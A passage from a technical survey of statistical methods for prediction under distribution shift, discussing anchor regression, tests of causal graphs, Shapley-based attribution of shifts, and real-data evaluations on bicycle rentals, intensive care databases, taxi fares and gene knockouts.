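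Estimates can also lie close together because $X$ is almost a copy of $H$. Suppose the anchor moves $H$, $X$ measures $H$ with an error of variance 0.05, and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. The endpoints are 2.90 and 3, although the causal effect of $X$ is 1. With 1,000 cases, a test would fail to detect the difference between the endpoints about half the time. The theorem applies only to exact equality, and near equality does not imply weak confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard anchor stability as most useful for screening many possible causal effects at once, such as those between genes.

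### The graph

A mechanism-based shift set needs a causal graph, and a graph constrains the data through its missing arrows. Each variable must be independent of everything it does not influence, once its direct causes are known. In the medical example, age and disease influence the test order, and disease and the order influence the laboratory result. The only missing arrow is from age to the result, so among patients with the same disease status and order status, the result should be unrelated to age.

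Reversing one arrow, so that the order causes the disease, would be absurd in medicine. But the reversed graph implies the same single independence, so no amount of data on these four variables can distinguish the two graphs. Their predictions differ for a new testing policy. If the disease causes the order, testing healthy patients more freely lowers the share of patients with an order who are ill, whereas with the arrow reversed that share would not change.

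Even the implied independences are hard to test. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove a limit on tests of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous variable $Z$. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution with this independence, it also rejects at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution without it, so it is no better than rejecting at random. Because $Z$ is continuous, no two cases share exactly the same value of it. Its distant decimals could encode everything that links $X$ and $Y$, and a finite sample cannot rule this out.

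The theorem also covers comparing a conditional distribution in two places, which an analyst must do to confirm that a mechanism has stayed the same. For example, whether two hospitals have the same rate of disease at every exact age is untestable in this sense. If the records give only a few age bands, the analyst can test whether the rates match within each band.

In practice, analysts assume some smoothness in how $X$ and $Y$ depend on $Z$. Shah and Peters propose regressing $X$ on $Z$ and $Y$ on $Z$, then testing whether the residuals are correlated. The false alarm rate is correct in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. Many standard regression methods meet this condition when the relations are smooth. The test has little power against dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated, such as when $X$ affects only the spread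 of $Y$.

Tests of real graphs therefore produce many apparent violations. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) checked three graphs that experts broadly accept. Tests at the 5 per cent significance level rejected 8 per cent of the independences implied by the graph of a protein network, 22 per cent for a cloud computing application and 50 per cent for the attributes of cars. Counting violations would have meant rejecting all three graphs.

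Eulig and colleagues instead compare the graph with copies of itself with the variables randomly swapped. If at most 5 per cent of the copies have as few violations as the original, the graph is significantly better than chance, and they call it corroborated but not verified. All three graphs passed. The procedure can also show that a graph implies too little to be tested. In the medical example, four of the 24 ways to arrange the four variables imply the same independence as the original. One copy in six therefore fits as well as the original whatever the data, which is above the 5 per cent limit, so the graph cannot pass.

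Being better than chance is a low standard for a worst-case guarantee, since one wrong arrow can change which shifts the set contains. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests whether the graph is the true one, and a single abnormal case can be enough to reject it. The test relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a fault makes a database extremely slow and a web page that depends on it slightly slow. A graph in which the page slows the database would imply that the slight delay caused the extreme one, which is unlikely.

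The score of each variable is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme, given the variable's direct causes in the proposed graph. If the graph is correct, the scores of all variables except the one where the fault began are independent and follow the standard exponential distribution. With ten such variables, a largest score of 7, which corresponds to a one in 1,100 event, gives a p-value of

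$$1 - (1 - e^{-7})^{10} \approx 0.009.$$

Orchard and colleagues prove that their tests can detect reversed arrows and graphs that list unaffected variables as causes of affected ones. An extra arrow need not raise any score, so a graph with too many arrows can pass. The tests also require good estimates of the conditional distributions, and a correction if the analyst chose the case being tested because it looked abnormal.

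They applied the tests to a cloud application, using the map of which service calls which, with its arrows reversed, as the causal graph. When traffic was high, they rejected the graph for almost all faults, although the permutation test found it better than random. For a laboratory device whose causal structure is well understood, they rejected the graph no more often than the significance level allows. These results suggest that a graph from system documentation can be useful even if it is wrong.

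### Will the next shift follow the assumed directions?

A correct graph and a valid anchor do not determine where the next shift will act. The training data cannot determine it either, because the anchor model reproduces every difference between the averages of the training environments.

An analyst can hold out one environment and treat it as new. If projectability holds, the residual $Y - X^\top b^{\to\infty}$ has mean zero in every environment whose shift lies in the anchor's directions. A mean clearly different from zero in the held-out environment refutes the assumption. An analyst with two large datasets can also compare the limiting coefficients from each. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that $b^{\to\infty}$ is the same in both if the shifts stay in the anchor's directions and the noise differs only by an overall scale.

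Passing the test gives weaker evidence than failing it. If ten hospitals all pass and future hospitals arise in the same way, the data are still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with one in four future hospitals having a shift in a new direction. This assumes that the test would have caught every such shift.

Mechanism-based sets can fail in the same way. In the sepsis study, the set allowed only test ordering to change, but the share of patients with sepsis also differed, at 2.1 per cent in Hospital A and 2.8 per cent in Hospital B. Even if Hospital B had only 10,000 patients, the standard error of its share would be about 0.17 percentage points. The difference is much larger than chance would explain, so something besides test ordering had changed.

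Data from the deployment site provide the most direct check. In the small model, the anchor moved the means of $X$ and $Y$ by $(1,1)$ per unit, as any shift in $X$ does, while a shift in $H$ moves them by $(1,3)$. The difference $Y - X$ therefore has mean zero under any shift in $X$, and a nonzero mean at the deployment site is evidence of some other shift.

| What shifted | Average of $X$ | Average of $Y$ | Average of $Y - X$ |
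|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $H$ by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $Y$ by 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X$ by 0.5 and $Y$ by 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Since $Y - X = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$ has variance 5, its average over 400 labelled cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{5/400} \approx 0.11$. A shift of 0.5 in $H$ moves this average by 1, or about nine standard errors, which is clear evidence that the shift lies outside the set. About 70 labelled cases give an 80% chance of detecting a shift in $H$ of 0.37, the size at which the predictor with $\gamma = 5$ starts to exceed its guaranteed error.

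The check does not identify which variable shifted. The second and fourth rows of the table have the same averages, the variables are normal, and the shifts leave the covariances unchanged, so the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is the same in both rows. Any predictor therefore has the same current loss in both. Which variable shifted matters only for predicting what will happen if the shift grows.

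Without outcomes, as an earlier section showed, the distribution of $X$ cannot reveal whether $X$ or $H$ shifted, however many cases the analyst has.

Another measurement could distinguish a shift in $H$ from a shift in $X$. Suppose the site also records $X_2 = H + \varepsilon_2$, which the anchor did not move in training. The average of $X_2$ changes when $H$ shifts but not when $X$ does. More generally, if there are more predictors than directions of past shift, unlabelled data can reveal a change in the predictors' averages that those directions cannot produce, but not a shift in $Y$ alone.

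### Attributing a shift to mechanisms

Once an analyst knows that something has changed, causal attribution methods estimate how much each mechanism contributed to the change. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) does this for a change in the distribution of one variable, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) for a change in a model's performance. Both start from a causal graph and data from before and after the shift. The analyst replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how each replacement changes the quantity of interest.

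The contribution of a mechanism depends on which others have already changed, so the methods average over all orders. For $n$ mechanisms, the Shapley value of mechanism $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \big[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the quantity when the mechanisms in $S$ have changed, and $S_\pi$ contains those that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The contributions add up to the total change, and a mechanism that did not change gets zero.

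The laboratory-testing model from the earlier section on finished models shows why this can be useful. Suppose the share of sick patients falls from 50 to 30 per cent and doctors test 50 per cent of the sick instead of 73. Accuracy falls from 74.8 to 71.0 per cent. Changing the testing policy lowers accuracy by 10.8 points if it happens first and by 6.5 if it happens second. The policy's contribution is the average, a loss of 8.6 points, and the change in the share of sick patients contributes a gain of 4.8. A manager who saw only the total loss of 3.8 points would underestimate the damage from the new policy.

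The attribution is reliable only if the graph is correct. Suppose the analyst uses the graph $X \to Y$ for the small model and does not know about $H$. Without shifts, the regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope 2. When $X$ shifts by 0.5, the average of $Y$ rises by 0.5. The attribution assigns $+1$ to the mechanism for $X$ and $-0.5$ to the mechanism for $Y$, although the equation for $Y$ has not changed. When $H$ shifts by 0.5, the contributions are $+1$ and $+0.5$, although neither variable's equation has changed. Attribution therefore cannot independently test the causal assumption when there may be hidden confounders.

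Estimates from small data sets are also imprecise. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the approach to scans of 53 multiple sclerosis patients from four centres, with lesions marked by seven annotators. When the annotators differed, the annotation mechanism accounted for a change of 7.4 per cent in the overlap between predicted and marked lesions, and image acquisition for 1.6 per cent. When the images differed, acquisition accounted for 6.5 per cent and annotation for 2.6 per cent. In both cases the mechanism that differed had the larger effect, as one would hope, but the spreads around these averages were 5.8 to 9.1 points, more than the differences between the mechanisms.

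Leest and colleagues note that attributing performance changes in this way requires a known causal graph and labelled data from both environments. Software systems come closest to having a known graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) treats a failed data-processing job as a changed mechanism, which shows up when a variable changes but its direct causes do not. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) uses the same Shapley averaging to rank the possible root causes of a change in a variable's mean.

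*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a test of whether an explanation proposed by the analyst, such as a change in the distribution of one group of variables, accounts for the loss of performance in every subgroup, up to a chosen tolerance. Suppose a hospital suspects that its new testing policy is responsible. The test can reject that explanation if the model has also become much worse for elderly patients in a way that the policy cannot explain. The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so someone who knows the hospital still has to propose the ones worth testing.

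## Do the guarantees hold on real data?

Researchers can use real data to test whether a method predicts better than least squares in a new place or time, and whether its error there stays below the worst case computed from the training data. The two results can differ, because a cautious predictor may do better than least squares at a site whose shift lies far outside the shift set, where the guarantee does not apply. Published studies of anchor regression and related methods have concentrated on the first test.

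### Bicycle rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They took the square root of the counts, removed the effects of weekdays and holidays, and predicted the result from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The anchor was the day. They cut the two years into five consecutive blocks of about five months, fitted the model to four blocks and tested it on the fifth, so no test day was in the training data. They computed the average squared error for each test day and compared quantiles of these daily errors.

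A larger $\gamma$ lowered the error on the worst days and raised it slightly on the best ones, as the theory predicts. At the 90 per cent quantile of the error, which one day in ten exceeds, the best $\gamma$ was about 2 and gave an error 10 per cent lower than least squares. The gains were largest at very high and very low quantiles and small on a typical day.

The best values of $\gamma$ match the quantile formula for normal data only roughly. Besides the gap between 2 and 2.71 noted earlier, the formula gives 0.004 for the 5 per cent quantile, whereas the best value was about 0.35. The 10 per cent gain is also somewhat optimistic, because Rothenhäusler and colleagues chose the best $\gamma$ on the same test blocks they used to measure the gain. An analyst who had to fix $\gamma$ beforehand would probably gain less.

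### Genes that recur across tissues

Their other data set contains 11,688 tissue samples from deceased donors, with the activity of 12,948 genes in each. They analysed the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples. They looked for the genes whose activity is most strongly associated with a target gene's, and checked whether the same genes came up in another tissue.

The anchors were the donor's sex, the genotyping equipment, summaries of the donor's genes, and PEER factors, which are estimates of hidden sources of variation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that PEER factors are not strictly exogenous, because researchers compute them partly from the gene activity. They ranked each gene by the smallest absolute value of its coefficient for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a gene ranked high only if its coefficient stayed away from zero over that whole range. They also ranked genes by an ordinary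 lasso fitted after removing the effect of the anchors. Over 200 randomly chosen target genes, the top 20 or fewer genes from one tissue reappeared among the top genes of another tissue more often with the anchor ranking than with the lasso ranking.

This is evidence about selecting variables. Predicting across tissues is close to hopeless with these data. A lasso explained 37 per cent of the variance on new samples from the same tissue, but in a different tissue it did slightly worse than predicting the average. A worst-case bound on such errors would be of little use.

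### Intensive care

The largest test, by Londschien and colleagues, used data on 400,000 patients, with ten million observations from nine intensive care databases in North America, Europe and China. The models predicted four outcomes: blood creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, blood lactate four hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and circulatory failure within eight hours. The anchor was the database. Six databases were used for training, and the model tested on each of them was trained on the other five. The remaining three, which the researchers expected to be the most dissimilar, were used only for testing: a group of hospitals around Chicago, a hospital in Zigong whose database includes only patients with a suspected infection, and a children's hospital in Zhejiang.

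The table compares models with $\gamma > 1$ to the same type of model with $\gamma = 1$.

| Outcome and model | Improvement in new databases |
|---|---|
| Creatinine, linear | 1 to 3 per cent lower squared error in Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital; smaller gains in two American databases |
| Creatinine, boosted trees | About 1 per cent lower squared error in four databases; about 3 per cent in the children's hospital |
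| Acute kidney injury, boosted trees | About 1 per cent better precision–recall score in some databases; about 4 per cent in the children's hospital |
| Lactate and circulatory failure | Gains in some databases, often the most dissimilar ones |

The precision–recall score measures how well a model finds rare events without raising too many false alarms.

To show whether gains as small as 1 per cent matter, Londschien and colleagues converted them into the equivalent number of local patients, the measure of dissimilarity described earlier. In several databases, including Salzburg and Zigong, anchor regression roughly doubled that number compared with $\gamma = 1$. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but it was equivalent to few local patients because outside data help so little there.

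The conversion also shows when an outside model is useful. With very few labelled patients, a hospital does best to use the outside model as it is. With more, it does better to refit that model to its own patients, and eventually a model trained only on local data works best. For the training databases other than Salzburg, outside data stopped helping at roughly 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Protection against shifts therefore matters most to hospitals with few labelled records, for which Londschien and colleagues describe predictions in new databases as "rather poor".

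These results are favourable, whereas earlier comparisons in this field found that specialised methods gave little benefit over simple baselines. However, two details weaken the evidence. The table shows the gains available at a well-chosen strength, but cross-validation usually picked strengths that, as noted earlier, were probably too small for the three dissimilar databases. Two of the training databases also come from the same Boston hospital, in different years and with different record software, so a model tested on one had been trained on the other.

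In the experiment with different anchors, linear anchor regression could still improve lactate predictions in Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital when the anchor was a list of diagnosis codes. This is puzzling because staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences them, which violates the assumption that nothing in the model causes the anchor. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations, which is good news for practitioners. But if the benefit remains when the causal assumption is false, the assumption may not be what produces it. Penalising average errors that differ between groups of patients might simply be useful regularisation.

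Scale is a rival explanation for good performance in new hospitals. Several of the same researchers trained a large model on a wide collection of intensive care data without causal assumptions. In new databases, it also performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients.

### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested the tail-average version, CVaR anchor regression, on New York taxi trips. He trained the models on 6,033,360 trips from July 2019 to predict the logarithm of the total fare from distance, duration, time of day, payment type and a few other variables. The anchor was the pick-up zone, of which there were 261. The test set contained 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, when the pandemic had emptied much of the city.

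In Londschien's linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering the tail share $\alpha$ and the strength $\gamma$ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of the test data, by zone, while overall average error stayed about the same. In fits with similar overall error, the improvement extended to roughly the worst fifth. Londschien presents these results in charts and compares them with ordinary anchor regression, so the text contains no percentage gain over least squares.

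Nearly all the zones in the April data also appear in the July data, so the main change is the date. The July data contain no variation due to the pandemic. The guarantee covers larger versions of the differences between zones, and the April shift may not be one of them. The result is therefore encouraging for the method as a heuristic, but it comes from one shift in one city. Londschien also matched the fits by their error in April, which nobody could have known in July.

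### Gene knockouts

In the studies so far, nobody knows in which direction the test data shifted. Kostin and colleagues came closer to a controlled test with an experiment in which biologists had switched off individual genes and measured the activity of 622 genes in single cells. They chose 28 target genes and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which one of those three predictors had been switched off. Test cells came from the same knockout, from a knockout of another predictor, or from a mixture. With three training knockouts and four mixtures, each target gene gave 12 combinations, or 336 in all.

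When every test cell came from the knockout in the training data, anchor regression and DRIG, the variant that also uses differences in spread, had the lowest errors. Both had higher errors than least squares as soon as some test cells came from a new knockout. The errors of the established invariance-based methods also rose markedly as the test cells moved further from the average of the untreated ones. Kostin and colleagues' predictor, which guards against every causal model that fits the training data, had a fairly stable error, and its lead grew with the share of test cells from new knockouts.

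This is the most informative real-data test of the theory, because the experimenters knew which variable they had disturbed. The method worked as intended where the shift followed the direction seen in training. The experiment still doesn't match the model exactly, because switching off a gene replaces its mechanism, whereas the theory adds a quantity to it. The experiment is also easier than most applications, since each knockout acts directly on a predictor and none acts directly on the outcome.

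### Causal features against all features

The evidence most often cited against causal methods concerns the extreme case, in which the analyst uses only causes of the outcome to guard against shifts of any size. In the comparison by Nastl and Hardt described earlier, models with all features beat models with only causal features on all 16 tabular tasks, both in the training domains and in new ones.

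To give causal methods a better chance, Nastl and Hardt also tested algorithms that look for relations that stay the same across domains, such as invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. These typically did no better than standard models restricted to features with a causal or arguably causal role. Algorithms that infer causes from data either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than those the researchers had selected themselves. Nastl and Hardt cite earlier benchmarks on images and tables in which no specialised method systematically beat ordinary training either. The abstract of an early version of the paper advised people who want to generalise to new domains to train the best possible model on all available features, but the abstract of the conference version omits that sentence.

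Accuracy is a coarse measure for this purpose. In the diabetes task, the best models for each set of features, and even a constant prediction, all appear to have accuracies within about a percentage point of each other in new domains. Accuracy falls from around 87 to around 83 per cent in the new domain, and much of that fall is probably because diabetes is more common there, which affects every predictor.

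Machlanski and colleagues replied mainly that many of the supposedly causal features had themselves changed their relation to the outcome. In the task on public health insurance, the features with large changes included age and difficulties with memory or sight. They add that a causal feature may be recorded too noisily to be of much use while a symptom of the outcome is recorded well, and that a non-causal relation may fail in some conceivable environment and still hold in all the environments of a given study. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations support the earlier point that models with all features do better under weak shifts, since causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift.

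If the reply about weak shifts is right, real differences between states, hospitals and population groups are usually too small for causal predictors to do better, and an analyst who expects similar differences should use all the features. The criticism of the feature labels is stronger. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether each feature's relation to the outcome was stable before calling the feature causal. That would have improved the selection, but the features would then have been chosen for stability in the data and not from causal knowledge. Anchor regression already works in roughly that way. It keeps every feature and reduces the weight of those that make the errors differ between environments, so the dispute over which features to discard largely doesn't apply to it.

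The kind of shift matters too. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in image data are mostly changes in the images themselves, because people label the same image the same way everywhere. In tabular data, the relation between the features and the outcome often changes because of missing variables and hidden confounders. The paper's experiments cover 7,650 shifts between places, built from three data sets on income, mobility and public health insurance. Nastl and Hardt's tasks also include two of these topics.

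If such changes are common, a shift set that holds the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ fixed leaves out the usual kind of shift. As the small model showed, causal coefficients don't protect against a shift in a hidden variable, and an anchor regression set covers such a shift only if the variable also shifted between the training environments. The paper warns that the training data may reveal little about the new place, a limitation that also appeared with the gene knockouts.

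### Did the errors stay below the computed worst case?

None of the five studies of anchor regression and its variants compared an observed error on real data with the worst case computed from the training data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues came closest by comparing the best strengths for the bicycle data with the theoretical ones, but they did not report whether the guaranteed error level held. Subbaswamy and colleagues' sepsis experiment, which used a shift set defined by changes to chosen mechanisms, compared the observed error with the computed worst case for one model at one hospital, and the two figures were roughly equal. On simulated data, where the model holds by construction, the error of Kostin and colleagues' estimator closely matched the theoretical minimum.

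The published summary of the intensive care data is enough to make the comparison for one very simple predictor. Londschien and colleagues list the average and standard deviation of log creatinine in each database. Take the predictor that assigns every patient the training average. The anchor regression theorem covers this predictor as well, with all its coefficients equal to zero. Its certified worst case is

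$$\text{average variance within databases} + \gamma \times \text{variance between database averages}.$$

Its actual error in a new database is the variance there plus the squared distance between the new average and the training average. Dividing that squared distance by the variance between the training averages gives the smallest $\gamma$ that could cover the shift. The table uses $\gamma = 4$, the top of the range cross-validation usually selected. As in the study, each of the first six databases is tested after training on the other five, and the last three are tested after training on all six.

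| New database | Smallest $\gamma$ that could cover it | Certified worst case at $\gamma = 4$ | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 207 US hospitals | 0.0 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Switzerland | 11 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Boston, 2001–2008 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Boston, 2008–2022 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Salzburg | 14 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Chicago | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Zigong | 20 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
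| Children's hospital, Zhejiang | 220 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The actual error exceeds the certified error in five of the nine databases. The excess in the later Boston data is small enough that it could come from rounding, since the published figures have only two decimals, but rounding is less likely to explain the other four.

Comparing the errors is nevertheless a poor test of whether the shift was in the set, because some databases are harder to predict than others, which also complicated the choice of $\gamma$. In the 207 US hospitals and in the earlier Boston data, the average hardly moved, and the error is higher only because creatinine varies more among the patients there. The guarantee does not cover such noisier hospitals. In the Swiss and Salzburg databases, the averages moved much further than $\gamma = 4$ allows, yet the errors are far below the bound because the patients vary less.

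A real model uses each patient's earlier creatinine readings, so its errors would be much smaller than these and might well stay below its own bound. But the column of strengths applies to every predictor, because it describes the shift itself. Under the linear model, no $\gamma$ below about 200 can cover the children's hospital, which is unsurprising because children have much lower creatinine than adults. So the 3 per cent gain there came without any guarantee at the strengths that cross-validation selected.

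A small value in that column doesn't prove that a shift is in the set either, because it reflects only the average outcome. The children's hospital's average lactate is close to that of the training databases and would need a strength of only about 0.03, yet outside records were as little help there for lactate as for creatinine.

A better check would examine the two parts of a fixed predictor's error separately. The analyst would compare the squared average residual in each new environment with $\gamma$ times the average of the same quantity over the training environments, and would then look at the residual variance. This requires outcomes from many new environments, each with enough cases to estimate its average residual precisely. The taxi data come close, with 235 zones and about 860 test trips per zone on average. Londschien used them to compare methods, and did not report how many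 zones shifted more in April 2020 than the chosen $\gamma$ allowed.
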